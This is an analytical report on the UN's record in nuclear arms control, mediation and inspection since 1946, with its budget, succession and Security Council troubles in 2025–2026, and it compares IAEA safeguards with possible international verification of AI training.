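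Better design might have dealt with some of the objections. For example, both countries could have declared their uranium and laboratories on the same day, which would have answered Wallace's complaint. The deeper problem, according to Zaidi and Dafoe, was that monitoring thorough enough to reassure Washington would have exposed the Soviet Union to attack. They find it hard to imagine any scheme that avoided this. They think success would have required a very different history, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or rough military equality between the two countries. They rightly warn that this is a single case and that historians have studied the Soviet side much less. I find their conclusion convincing mainly because what is known about Stalin suggests he had already decided to build the bomb, so a better sequence of steps would have been of little use.

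These years are also a test of the theory of preventive war. The United States was about to lose a huge advantage, and Fearon would expect a government in that position to consider attacking. Several American generals argued for an attack, and even Bertrand Russell, a philosopher with pacifist sympathies, wanted Washington to threaten war. Zaidi and Dafoe give several reasons why Truman did not attack, including public exhaustion after the Second World War and the likelihood that Soviet troops would occupy much of Europe in response.

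Their other explanation is that American officials knew little about the Soviet programme and underestimated it, so they felt no urgency. If international inspectors had correctly reported in 1948 that a Soviet bomb was a year away, they might have strengthened the case for war. This suggests that better information does not always help to keep the peace, and that information about a rival's progress is safest when that progress is also limited.

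### U Thant and the Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962 American spy planes photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba. President Kennedy announced a naval blockade, which he called a quarantine, to begin on 24 October. Because both superpowers had a veto, the Security Council could do little more than give them a place to argue in public. Any UN mediation had to come from U Thant, the Burmese diplomat who was acting Secretary-General.

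*Unsung Mediator* (Dorn and Pauk, 2009) reconstructs U Thant's part in the Cuban missile crisis from American, Soviet and UN records. Almost half of the UN's members, most of them non-aligned, urged him to step in. On 24 October 1962 he wrote to Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, asking them to suspend the Soviet arms shipments to Cuba and the American naval quarantine for two to three weeks. The Americans disliked the letter because it didn't mention the missile sites, and they tried to delay it. The Soviet ambassador scolded Thant for failing to condemn the blockade. But Khrushchev accepted the proposal the next day.

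Late on the 24th, before that reply arrived, Kennedy had decided to work through Thant. He wanted to give Khrushchev "enough of an out" to stop his ships without appearing to surrender. The State Department drafted points for an appeal, and the American ambassador, Adlai Stevenson, handed them to Thant on a single typed page the next morning. Dorn and Pauk found the page in the UN archives. Thant sent the points to Khrushchev almost word for word, as his own appeal. On 26 October Khrushchev agreed to keep his ships out of the interception area for a limited time. Meanwhile Kennedy had told the British prime minister that he didn't want a fight with a Soviet ship while Thant was trying to arrange this.

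Dorn and Pauk find that most historians have given Thant little attention, whether they credit Kennedy's firmness or accuse him of taking needless risks. Some of Thant's admirers have claimed too much. Stevenson told a Senate committee in 1963 that Thant's intervention had led to the diversion of the Soviet ships. But Soviet records described by the National Security Archive, an American research institute, show that early on 23 October, more than a day before Thant's first letter, Moscow ordered 16 missile-carrying ships to turn back. Thant could have influenced only the ships that were still coming, such as tankers, though a clash over one of those might have started a war.

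Columbia Magazine credits other go-betweens, including Attorney General Robert Kennedy, who negotiated secretly with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. Those talks produced the private American assurance about removing missiles from Turkey, in which Thant had no part. However, on 24 October he had publicly suggested the other half of the deal, that the Soviet Union withdraw its missiles in return for an American promise not to invade Cuba. The warmest recent account is *U Thant helped save the world from nuclear war in 1962*, by his grandson Thant Myint-U (2025), which discusses what it calls Thant's forgotten role. History Today's *‘Peacemaker’ by Thant Myint-U review* describes the grandson's biography of Thant as intimate but "mournfully nostalgic".

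Thant probably gained Kennedy and Khrushchev a day or two and gave Khrushchev a dignified reason to accept the delay. That was valuable, but he didn't settle the crisis. Another neutral figure might have done the same, though few had his standing with both governments and daily contact with their diplomats. The UN contributed less to verification. Cuba's leader, Fidel Castro, refused to admit inspectors, so American ships and aircraft had to check the missiles on the decks of departing Soviet ships.

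The crisis had also shown that formal messages between Washington and Moscow could take many hours to deliver and translate. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a hotline, which carried text instead of speech to reduce misunderstandings. Their diplomats signed the agreement in Geneva, where a disarmament conference was meeting, but the hotline was bilateral and did not depend on the UN. During the Arab–Israeli war of 1967, President Johnson used it to tell Moscow that American aircraft were flying to help a damaged American ship, not to join the war.

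A hotline is good for that sort of message, but it can't provide a proposal from a neutral party, as Thant did. The channel for AI incidents that the United States and China announced in 2026 has the same strength and limitation.

### The atomic energy agency and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Assembly dissolved its Atomic Energy Commission in 1952. The next year President Eisenhower proposed to the Assembly a more modest agency that would help countries use nuclear power and check that they didn't use its help to make weapons. The Soviet Union eventually agreed, and the IAEA opened in 1957. It didn't own the world's mines or run its dangerous plants, and it had no authority over the superpowers' bombs. *you need to know about the baruch plan*, another LessWrong post, calls the agency "much weaker" than what Baruch had proposed. That is true, but its limited powers are also why both superpowers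 could accept it.

*Safeguards*, the agency's system of checks, work like a financial audit. A government declares how much nuclear material it has and where, and plant operators record everything that enters and leaves. Inspectors compare the records with what they count, weigh and sample, and they leave seals and cameras in place between visits. If a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 100 kg and ships out 80 kg, it should finish with 520 kg. If inspectors find only 510 kg, someone has to explain the missing 10 kg.

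The International Atomic Energy Agency uses about 8 kg of plutonium as the amount at which it can no longer rule out that a bomb could be made. At a plant that handles 800 kg a year, a 1% measurement error would equal that amount. Large plants therefore need cameras, seals and frequent visits as well as measurements.

Until 1968 safeguards mostly covered particular plants and shipments. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), states without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and to put all their nuclear material under safeguards. In return they could use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and the nuclear powers promised to negotiate towards disarmament. The treaty recognised five nuclear powers, defined as countries that had tested a weapon before 1967.

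Washington and Moscow drafted much of the Non-Proliferation Treaty together, and in 1967 they submitted identical texts to an 18-nation committee in Geneva. But they couldn't promise on behalf of other states that those states would forgo nuclear weapons. Countries such as Sweden and Japan had more reason to do so if their neighbours did too, so the treaty had to be open to all. Ireland had started the process with a General Assembly resolution in 1961, other non-nuclear states pressed for the treaty's promise on disarmament, and the Assembly endorsed the result in June 1968. The Geneva committee was formally separate from the UN, so a conference outside the organisation might have produced a similar treaty. That treaty would still have needed inspectors, and the UN-linked International Atomic Energy Agency already existed. The Security Council's deadlock hardly mattered, because the Council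 didn't have to draft or approve the treaty.

Like the Baruch Plan, the NPT puts disarmament last, and it sets no date for it. Non-nuclear states accepted terms that Stalin would not, largely because most of them were not close to having a bomb and could gain more from stopping their neighbours from getting one. Some also had American or Soviet protection. In 1963 Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine have them. The treaty is part of the reason, as is American pressure on allies such as South Korea.

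Safeguards have failed at both detection and enforcement. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq, an NPT member, had been running a secret weapons programme while they were checking its declared sites. The International Atomic Energy Agency later drew up an additional agreement that gives it wider access, but signing is voluntary. In North Korea, inspectors found that their samples did not match the country's account of its plutonium. In 1993 the agency's governing board, where no state has a veto, reported North Korea to the Security Council, which asked it to comply but imposed no sanctions. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003. The Council imposed sanctions only after the country tested a bomb in 2006.

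### Nuclear limits after New START

The superpowers limited their own arsenals through bilateral treaties, beginning in 1972. The last of these, New START, allowed the United States and Russia 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and let them inspect each other's bases. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. This left the two countries without a bilateral limit on strategic weapons for the first time in decades (Lewis and Stein, *(Just Like) New START is Over*, 2026). They reportedly agreed informally to do nothing drastic for six months.

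That period passed without a replacement. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in August that Moscow had offered to keep the main limits for a time, while Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. The Russian state broadcaster Vesti quoted a Russian diplomat who accused the Americans of preparing to put more warheads on existing missiles and to convert some aircraft to carry nuclear weapons. *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (DeCamp, 2026) reported that talks still had not begun at the end of September.

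*Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reported that the American, Russian and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen in November and agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks. They also reaffirmed that a nuclear war must never be fought, but this statement doesn't limit any country's warheads.

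The UN had no part in New START, so the treaty's end is little evidence of the UN's decline. It does suggest that governments cannot count on bilateral agreements to compensate if the UN weakens further, because a rivalry that paralyses the Security Council can also end a bilateral treaty.

### An atomic energy agency for AI

Academics, technology executives and UN Secretary-General António Guterres have all compared AI with nuclear energy, and some have called for an equivalent of the IAEA. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025), a paper on AI and international law, finds no political will to create anything so elaborate. Guterres had been enthusiastic about the idea, but the Global Digital Compact that UN members adopted in 2024 did not mention an agency. The paper also argues that AI weapons, unlike atomic bombs, may be neither expensive to build nor difficult to hide. That fairly describes many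 AI weapons, but training a frontier model still takes a large data centre, thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity.

Very few factories make the most advanced chips, so an agency could in principle register each chip, record its sale and visit data centres to check that it was there. Inspectors could also ask a developer to rerun a randomly chosen part of its training, then compare the result with the developer's records. These checks resemble accounting for nuclear material, and they might reveal a large undeclared training project.

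This kind of accounting would work much less well for the AI model itself. If someone steals plutonium, the total no longer adds up, but a thief who copies a model leaves the original in place. A finished model can fit on a few hard drives, and anyone who has it can adapt it with far less computing than it took to train. Eight kilograms of plutonium are about as dangerous now as they were in 1968, but better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips a developer needs to reach a given level of ability. An agency would therefore have to keep lowering its thresholds and inspecting more sites.

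Zaidi and Dafoe add that private companies lead AI development, whereas governments controlled early nuclear technology. Private ownership alone would not prevent inspection, since the IAEA already inspects privately owned nuclear plants under agreements with governments. Inspecting AI would be harder mainly because businesses everywhere use it and inspectors might learn a developer's most valuable secrets. Zaidi and Dafoe also note that a country gains less from more nuclear weapons once it can reliably retaliate after an attack, and they see no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop being worth having.

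*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of the field, reports that some researchers want to revive the Baruch Plan's idea of international control. If an international laboratory were the only body allowed to train the most dangerous systems, any other large training project would be a clear warning, just as Baruch said of nuclear plants. But the leading country would have to give up its lead, and its rivals would have to trust it to do so. The review also cites a warning, much like Wallace's complaint in 1946, that rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one nation's advantage.

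An AI version of the NPT, under which the United States and China kept frontier AI and other countries did without it, would be easier for those two to accept but much harder for everyone else. Most countries in 1968 gave up a weapon they did not have and could still build nuclear power stations, while countries that gave up frontier AI would lose a technology their economies could use. Such a treaty might keep dangerous systems from spreading, but it would do little about the race between the United States and China. The IAEA never inspected the American or Soviet arsenals. The superpowers limited those through treaties with each other and did not allow regular inspections of each other's missile bases until the late 1980s, after four decades of competition.

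## Money, membership and leadership at the UN in 2025 and 2026

The mediators and inspectors who made the UN useful in the early nuclear age needed governments to pay for them and to agree on who should lead them. In 2025 and 2026 governments did both badly, and the Security Council got less done.

### What the Council's numbers show

The Security Council adopted 44 resolutions in 2025, the fewest since 1991, according to the *January 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2025) by Security Council Report, a think tank that monitors the Council. The total has fallen every year since 2021, when it was 57. The fall seems to be continuing. The Council numbers its resolutions consecutively, and the one it adopted on 30 November 2026 to renew a panel of experts on Somalia was number 2839 (Xinhua's *UN Security Council renews mandate of expert panel assisting Al-Shabaab Sanctions Committee* (2026)), which makes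 28 resolutions in the first 11 months of the year.

The table compares these figures with longer averages. The veto figures come mainly from Security Council Report's *Living with the Veto* (2026) and a running tally, *Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026). A joint veto by Russia and China counts as two.

| Period | Resolutions per year | Vetoes per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1946–1989 | 15 | 5.3 |
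| 1990–2014 | 62 | 1.4 |
| 2015–2024 | 57 | 4.7 |
| 2025 | 44 | 4 |
| 2026, to 30 November | 28 so far | at least 5 so far |

The Security Council's permanent members now use the veto roughly as often as they did during the Cold War. About a quarter of the Cold War vetoes blocked countries from joining the UN, which hardly ever happens now. Excluding those, permanent members have used the veto slightly more often since 2015 than they did before 1990. More than a third of the draft resolutions they vetoed between 2015 and 2024 were about the civil war in Syria. France and the United Kingdom have not cast a veto since 1989.

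The United States cast two of the four Security Council vetoes in 2025, both against drafts on Gaza that the other 14 members supported. Russia cast the other two, against European amendments to a short American resolution calling for an end to the war in Ukraine. The Europeans had wanted the resolution to mention Ukraine's territorial integrity. The American text then passed with Russia's vote, while all five European members abstained.

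### What the numbers miss

Vetoes in the Security Council fell from eight in 2024 to four in 2025, but the United Nations reports in its review of 2025 that the Council also held fewer meetings, took fewer decisions and agreed unanimously less often. A government that expects a veto often doesn't bring its draft to a vote. Myanmar's delegate complained to the General Assembly of "de facto vetoes", according to a United Nations summary of the debate. The Council's 1945 design doesn't explain its failures on Myanmar and Sudan. Chinese and Russian resistance meant that it managed only one press statement on Myanmar's civil war in 2025. On Sudan it issued six press statements and renewed a sanctions panel, but it adopted nothing formal about the violence in Darfur.

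Security Council statements are a useful measure of agreement because they need the consent of all 15 members. The Council issued 34 press statements in 2025, compared with an average of 88 a year between 2013 and 2022. Its more formal presidential statements fell from an average of 22 a year in the 2010s to eight in 2025. That year, 61% of its resolutions were unanimous, down from 84% over the decade to 2023.

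The Council has also been slow to appoint chairs for its sanctions committees, a problem that veto counts don't capture. Its members take turns chairing the committees and have to agree on who gets which one. In 2025 they didn't agree until 29 May, then the longest delay on record. In August 2026 they were still arguing after almost eight months because of a dispute over sanctions on Iran, as Massoud (2026) reported in *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock*. Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) described the committees as working at a minimal level. Without a chair, a committee can be slow to approve exemptions or publish its experts' findings.

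A count also treats all vetoes as equal, although some do much more damage than others. Peacekeeping missions and expert panels have mandates that expire, so vetoing a renewal can end them, whereas vetoing a new proposal leaves things as they were. On 30 October 2026 Russia blocked an American draft that would have renewed the mission in Western Sahara, which had monitored a ceasefire there since 1991. The draft called Morocco's plan for the territory the only basis for negotiations, and Russia said that this prejudged the outcome. Russia had offered its own text, which would have kept the mission as it was. Gaston argues in *Beyond the Veto* that the Assembly could use its own powers to preserve some of the mission's work. Six weeks before the Western Sahara vote, Russia and China had ended the panel monitoring sanctions on Iran by vetoing its renewal, according to Anadolu Agency's *Russia,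 China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*.

There is some evidence that the Security Council still matters. In late 2025 the United States sought its approval for a new force to fight gangs in Haiti and for the US-backed Board of Peace in Gaza. China and Russia disliked both resolutions but abstained instead of voting no. This suggests that the United States was not wholly indifferent to the Council and that China and Russia did not only want to obstruct it.

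### Who pays for the UN

Governments fund the UN through *assessed contributions*, which are compulsory, and *voluntary contributions*, which they can reduce or stop at any time. The Assembly divides the regular budget, which pays for the UN's central staff and some political missions, by a formula based mainly on national income. The United States pays 22% and China about 20%. The permanent members pay a larger share of the peacekeeping budget, which has a separate formula. The United States pays 26% of it, China 24% and Russia 2.5%.

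Humanitarian agencies depend mostly on voluntary contributions, and until recently much of that money came from the United States. In 2024 the United States provided half of the World Food Programme's $9 billion budget and two-fifths of the refugee agency's, according to CEBRI, a Brazilian think tank. When Washington cut its foreign aid in 2025, these agencies had no claim to the lost money, and the World Food Programme had to ration its aid.

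In November 2025 the United States owed $2.37 billion in unpaid peacekeeping dues, China $697 million and Russia $193 million. Part of the American debt is old, because Congress has for years capped payments at 25% of peacekeeping costs. About 40 countries were behind on some kind of UN dues in late 2025, according to e-mc2.gr's *The UN is our best defence against a third world war*. The threat of losing its vote in the General Assembly prompted the United States to make a large payment in September 2026.

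But late payments still do harm. The UN has small reserves and doesn't borrow on financial markets, so when cash runs short it has to stop spending. In a January 2026 letter to governments, Guterres also complained about a rule that makes the UN credit unspent money back to its members, even if it underspent because they hadn't paid.

### Cuts and the UN80 reforms

In October 2025 Guterres announced that the UN would cut peacekeeping spending by 15% and send home a quarter of its uniformed peacekeepers. By June 2026 missions had a little over 50,000 personnel (Lederer's *UN adopts resolution to ensure perpetrators of crimes against peacekeepers face justice* (2026)), about half as many as a decade earlier. The Security Council is now lowering its own ceilings too. In November it reduced those for the Central African Republic from 14,046 to 12,000 soldiers and from 2,999 to 2,265 police (Xinhua's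 *UN Security Council extends mandate of UN peacekeeping mission in CAR* (2026)). It wants the mission to hand some tasks to the government gradually, so this reduction may partly reflect progress. Progress can't explain a 25% cut across all missions, which will probably lead to more deaths.

Guterres had launched a wider reform programme, UN80, in March 2025. It looks for administrative savings, reviews the thousands of tasks that governments have given the UN since 1945, and considers merging agencies. Tharoor and Soloway (2025), in *A Trump-shaped wrecking ball swings toward a faltering United Nations*, put the planned staff cuts at 20% in 2026 and found little enthusiasm for the plan. Guterres proposed a 2026 budget with about 15% less money and 19% fewer posts. The Assembly approved about $3.45 billion, down from $3.72 billion for 2025.

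The review of tasks is the most promising part of UN80 and probably the hardest to complete. Guterres told governments in 2025 that the UN had supported 27,000 meetings and written 1,100 reports in the previous year, and that one in five reports had fewer than 1,000 downloads. He can cut the staff who write the reports, but only governments can cancel them, and most have at least one government that wants them. Fewer people will probably end up doing nearly the same work less well.

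### The American withdrawals

In January 2026 President Trump ordered the US government to stop participating in or funding 31 UN entities (GZERO Media's *Can the UN survive what comes next?* (2026)). They include UN Women, the UN Population Fund and the UN's main climate treaty. The United States remains a UN member, and most of the 31 have no separate membership to give up. The specialised agencies do have their own membership, and the United States left one of them, the World Health Organization (WHO), in the same month. It is due to leave another, UNESCO, the agency for education, science and culture, at the end of 2026. It has also stopped taking part in the Human Rights Council and stopped funding the agency for Palestinian refugees. These steps may not be permanent, since the United States left UNESCO in 1984 and 2018 and rejoined both times.

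Washington argues that the UN has grown wasteful and strayed from its purpose. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the organisations in the January order redundant and mismanaged. CSIS's *What Is the U.S. Posture Toward the United Nations?* reports that an earlier order, from February 2025, accused some UN bodies of abandoning the mission of peace and security and of spreading antisemitism. It also quotes Trump telling the Assembly that "empty words don't solve war". American diplomats say they want a return to basics. Rubio has gone further, calling the existing global order a weapon that others use against the United States, according to Chatham House's *Does the US want to weaken the UN* (2025).

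Guterres's own figures show that the complaint about waste has some merit. Critics object mainly to withdrawal as the remedy. One, in Global Issues' *Is the UN “Bloated, Unfocused, Outdated and Ineffective”?* (2025), asks why the United States would leave the WHO, which coordinates the response to pandemics, when it could stay and improve it. Barrett, Guéhenno and colleagues (2026), in *In Defense of Multilateralism*, list ten major UN achievements and ten recommendations for reform, so it is possible to defend the UN without defending its bureaucracy. Leaving is also a poor way to end duplication, because an agency the United States leaves carries on with other governments' money, and the United States has less say in what it does.

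The administration's spending doesn't fit its call for a return to basics very well either. Peacekeeping is one of the UN's most basic functions, but the administration's 2026 budget request to Congress included no money for it or for the UN's regular budget. The Pioneer's *Bilateral, the new multilateral* quotes the Congressional Research Service on this and on payments that the administration had delayed or halted. Officials could fairly argue for closing particular missions that have lasted for decades without settling anything, but that would not justify leaving the bills for the others unpaid.

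Drieskens (2026), in *The United Nations in the Age of American Transactionalism*, considers Washington's broad reviews of its role in the UN more consequential than its cuts to particular bodies. The uncertainty has done its own damage, because an agency waiting for the result of a review cannot plan as it could for a known loss of, say, a fifth of its income.

### The argument that the UN is decomposing

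Some scholars think it is a mistake to describe American policy towards international organisations as simple rejection. Romero and Patrick (2026) found in *Retreat, Rebel, Replace, or Reform?* that the policy is "far more mixed" and differs from one organisation to the next. In *The UN Isn’t Declining. It’s Decomposing*, Patrick and Zaritsky (2026) argue that this partial support is doing serious harm in peace and security.

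They reason that the UN's organs each do part of a single job. The Council authorises a mission, the Assembly finances it, and the Secretary-General's staff run it. Sanctions need both a Council vote and experts who can report violations. A great power that supports only the parts it likes can therefore leave those parts unable to work. The United States voted in 2023 to let African Union forces draw on UN money, then blocked adequate funding for them in Somalia in 2025. In Haiti it backed a force that the UN authorises but does not run, and had to lobby other countries to fly the troops in. In South Sudan it insisted on political benchmarks before it would renew the peacekeeping mission, which led to the first fight in 15 years over the mission's survival.

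The Somali case supports the argument best, because a mission without reliable money is almost the same as no mission. Patrick and Zaritsky are less convincing when they blame the Council's low output in 2025 partly on its four vetoes. Two of those were against amendments to a resolution that passed, so vetoes blocked at most two resolutions.

They also put much of the responsibility on the Trump administration, but some of the pattern is older and some of it isn't American. The Biden administration also opposed using UN dues for the force in Somalia. In 2024, the United States and its allies set up their own team to monitor sanctions on North Korea, but only after Russia had vetoed the UN's panel. Russia also ended the mission in Western Sahara, which Washington was trying to renew on its own terms. "Decomposing" seems a good description of the UN's peace and security work, but several permanent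 members are responsible for it.

Patrick and Zaritsky want senior American officials to agree on a strategy for reviving the UN's mission and to work with the next Secretary-General, who had still not been chosen in early December 2026.

### The contest to succeed Guterres

António Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026. The Council needs nine votes and no veto to recommend a successor, and the Assembly has never rejected the Council's choice. Before the formal vote, members hold secret straw polls in which they mark each candidate "encourage", "discourage" or "no opinion". In some rounds the permanent members use red ballots, which show whether a candidate might be vetoed but not by whom. The results are confidential but usually leak within hours.

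In the Security Council's first straw poll on the next secretary-general, on 30 July, Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica, who heads the UN's trade body, had ten favourable votes, and Carolyn Rodrigues-Birkett, Guyana's ambassador to the UN, had nine. By the third, on 18 September, Grynspan had nine and Rodrigues-Birkett eight, and both had more votes against them than in the first (Xinhua's *UN Security Council holds 3rd straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026)). After the ninth poll, on 20 November, the American ambassador, Mike Waltz, called on candidates without enough support to "step aside" (Massoud's *UN Security Council's ninth straw poll brings no resolution* (2026)). None of the leading four withdrew. The Council held its tenth poll on 30 November, and ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026) gives the four candidates' results.

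| Candidate | Encourage | Discourage | Permanent members among the "discourage" votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebeca Grynspan (Costa Rica) | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| Lana Nusseibeh (United Arab Emirates) | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| Carolyn Rodrigues-Birkett (Guyana) | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Rafael Grossi (Argentina) | 7 | 8 | 3 |

Grynspan has more than the nine votes she needs and would win if two permanent members stopped opposing her. Nusseibeh entered late and is gaining support. Three permanent members opposed her on 20 November and only one did ten days later, but she is still one vote short. She also faces accusations that her country has armed one side in Sudan's civil war, which it denies. Governments sometimes cast "discourage" votes to bargain, and these votes are not vetoes. But Gowan, who had expected a deal before Christmas, said a vacancy was becoming more credible by the day. As of 4 December, the Council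 had still not agreed on a candidate.

This is slow by recent standards, since Guterres needed only six rounds in 2016 and had the job by October, but not yet by older ones. The Council chose Kurt Waldheim on 21 December 1971, Javier Pérez de Cuéllar on 11 December 1981 and Kofi Annan on 13 December 1996. A choice before Christmas would be weak evidence of decline. An empty post on 1 January would be new, since no Secretary-General has ever reached the end of a term without a successor in place, according to The Straits Times' *UN could soon be leaderless as race to succeed Guterres stalls* (2026).

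The Charter doesn't say what should happen if Guterres's term ends without a successor. The Council could name an acting chief, perhaps a current under-secretary-general, or governments could extend Guterres's term temporarily. The Council and the Assembly could keep meeting. Daniel Safran-Hon, a former UN official, compares the organisation without a leader to a supertanker whose captain has died. An acting chief could do a great deal, he says, but couldn't make senior appointments or handle the budget. A gap of a few weeks would be embarrassing but probably not much worse. The UN went more than six weeks without a Secretary-General in 1961, between Dag Hammarskjöld's death in a plane crash and U Thant's appointment.

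The Assembly might also try to act without the Council. In 1950, after the Soviet Union vetoed a second term for Trygve Lie, the first Secretary-General, the Assembly extended his term by three years. The Soviet government then refused to deal with him, and he resigned in 1952. An Assembly majority can keep a Secretary-General in office, but that person is of little use as a mediator between great powers if one of them refuses contact.

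## The Security Council and the Iran war of 2026

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel bombed targets across Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. They acted without the Security Council's authorisation, and many commentators took the war as proof that the UN no longer matters once a great power has decided to fight. The war is a good test of that claim because the Council had been dealing with Iran's nuclear programme since 2006, and governments brought the war to the Council within hours.

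### The fighting and the mediators

The United States and Israel bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. In early 2026, American officials were again negotiating with Iran, through Oman. According to Security Council Report's *Emergency Meeting on the Military Escalation in the Middle East* (2026), Oman saw a possible breakthrough on 27 February because Iran might agree not to stockpile uranium. President Trump said he was unhappy with what Iran was offering, and the bombing began the next day.

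Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and at Gulf states that host American bases. It also closed the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about a fifth of the oil the world uses, to most shipping. A ceasefire began on 8 April, but talks in Pakistan failed within days, and the US Navy blockaded Iran. On 17 June the two governments signed a memorandum to end the war. They were exchanging strikes again nine days later, and the ceasefire collapsed on 8 July after Iran attacked merchant ships. In September Iran's Houthi allies in Yemen launched an offensive, and in October they attacked Saudi Arabia.

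The war has no settlement yet. In late October China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, called the American–Iranian talks deadlocked and expressed concern about talk of new strikes, Xinhua reported. A few days later Iran said contacts were continuing (The Irish Times, *Iran says contacts with US over ending war continue*, 2026).

Pakistan did most of the mediating, Qatar hosted indirect talks from 30 June, and the UN was not part of the negotiations. When Pakistan's prime minister announced a final text in June, the Secretary-General's spokesman would say only that the UN was "encouraged by the general tone of what we're hearing" (Global Issues' *UN ‘encouraged’ by talk of possible US-Iran ceasefire deal* (2026)). U Thant had been much more involved in the bargaining over Cuba in 1962.

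On the first day, António Guterres told the Council that the American and Israeli strikes had squandered a chance for diplomacy, criticised Iran's retaliation and called for an immediate ceasefire, according to UN News' *Iran strikes ‘squandered a chance for diplomacy’* (2026). Few people seem to have listened. The National's *The UN seems to be sliding into irrelevance* (2026) says its columnist could not remember a conflict in which the UN had been so completely on the sidelines, and quotes a former UN speechwriter who calls Guterres "the invisible man". Some of this criticism is unfair, because the Trump administration was pulling out of dozens of UN bodies and was unlikely to choose the head of the UN as its go-between, however energetic he was.

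Pakistan was also an elected member of the Council, and it appeared to vote with the aim of staying in contact with both sides. It supported a text condemning Iran and a Russian text that blamed nobody, then abstained on the most divisive votes.

### What the Council voted on

| Date (2026) | Meeting or proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 28 February | Emergency meeting, after requests from France, Bahrain, China, Russia and others | No decision |
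| 11 March | Gulf states' draft condemning Iran's attacks on its neighbours | Adopted as resolution 2817: 13 for, 2 abstentions |
| 11 March | Russian draft urging all sides to stop fighting | Failed: 4 for, 2 against, 9 abstentions |
| 7 April | Gulf states' draft on protecting ships in the Strait of Hormuz | Vetoed by China and Russia: 11 for, 2 abstentions |
| May | American and Bahraini draft threatening Iran with sanctions | No vote reported by early July |
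| 10 July | Meeting on Iran's nuclear programme | Went ahead after a procedural vote, over Russian and Chinese objections |
| September | Renewal of the panel monitoring sanctions on Iran | Vetoed by Russia and China |
| 27 October | Further meeting on the nuclear programme | Went ahead, again over Russian and Chinese objections |

In Resolution 2817 the Council condemned Iran's "egregious attacks" on seven neighbouring states and demanded that they stop. The resolution did not mention the American and Israeli strikes that started the war. IPS Journal called it one of the most one-sided resolutions the Council has passed. Bahrain, which drafted it for the Gulf states and Jordan, fairly replied that Iran was hitting its neighbours' homes and desalination plants and that they were entitled to say so. But the United States would have vetoed any criticism of its own attack, so the Council could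 condemn only Iran, which has no veto.

The Russian draft named no country and asked everyone to stop fighting and return to talks. Security Council Report's *The Middle East Crisis* (2026) records that only China, Russia, Pakistan and Somalia voted for it. The United States voted against it, but the draft had too little support to pass even without a veto. Several members thought the Council should concentrate on the text from the countries under attack. Even so, the Charter did not require anyone to abstain, and nine governments chose to do so on a plain request for a ceasefire in the second week of a war.

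Iran ignored resolution 2817. By early July Bahrain had counted 808 missile and drone attacks on its territory since the war began, including a strike on an ammonia tank in a residential area nearly four weeks after the vote (United Nations' *Implement Peace Deal Now, Speakers Urge, as Security Council Meets*). The resolution may have had some legal value for the Gulf states that struck back, because it affirmed the right of self-defence against Iran's attacks.

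Bahrain next sought help for shipping. Its first draft, on 21 March, would have let states use "all necessary means", the UN's usual phrase for military force, to keep the Strait of Hormuz open. Security Council Report's *Middle East Crisis* (2026) follows the text through six revisions. China and Russia objected that the draft set no clear limits on force, while France and Greece wanted to restrict force to defence. Bahrain first limited the authorisation to defensive means and then removed it entirely, so the final version only encouraged states to coordinate defensive measures such as naval escorts.

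China and Russia vetoed the resolution anyway, saying that it ignored the causes of the war and could still be read as permission to use force. The vote took place hours before a deadline Trump had set for Iran, warning that a "whole civilization" would die that night without a deal (Lederer and Amiri, 2026, *Russia and China veto watered-down UN resolution aimed at reopening the Strait*). Given that threat, China and Russia's fear of how Washington might use the text was not absurd. The veto probably did little harm to shipping, since Pakistan's ceasefire began the next day and by July France and the United Kingdom were leading a defensive naval mission of the kind the draft had encouraged.

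The United States then returned to the Council in May, when it and Bahrain proposed a resolution calling on Iran to stop attacking ships, reveal where it had laid mines, and end what they called illegal tolls. The National (2026) reported that more than 110 states co-sponsored the draft but that Russia and China resisted it. The draft threatened sanctions or other measures if Iran refused, according to Lederer (2026) in *UN resolution proposal would hit Iran with sanctions*. The UN's early July account of the Council's work on the war mentions no vote on the draft.

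### Sanctions and inspections

The most serious damage to the Council was in its older work on Iran's nuclear programme. In 2015 Iran agreed with the five permanent members and Germany to limit its nuclear activities in return for relief from sanctions. The Council endorsed the deal in resolution 2231, which included a mechanism, known to diplomats as *snapback*, to prevent a veto from blocking the return of sanctions. If a party to the deal complained of a serious breach, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote.

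The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018. Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback of UN sanctions in 2025, and by their account the sanctions returned on 28 September. Britain told the Council in July 2026 that every UN member was obliged to comply (UN Transcripts' *Non-proliferation*). Russia and China consider the snapback invalid and say that resolution 2231 expired in October 2025. They could not veto the July meeting, which went ahead with 11 votes in favour (APP's *Pakistan urges U.S. and Iran to abide by Islamabad Memorandum of Understanding*), but the same dispute led to the long delay over committee chairs and the September veto of the expert panel.

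Snapback worked as designed, but two permanent members of the Security Council refuse to recognise the resulting sanctions. Automatic sanctions can remove the need for a vote, but large economies still have to enforce them. An AI agreement that relied on automatic sanctions would have the same weakness.

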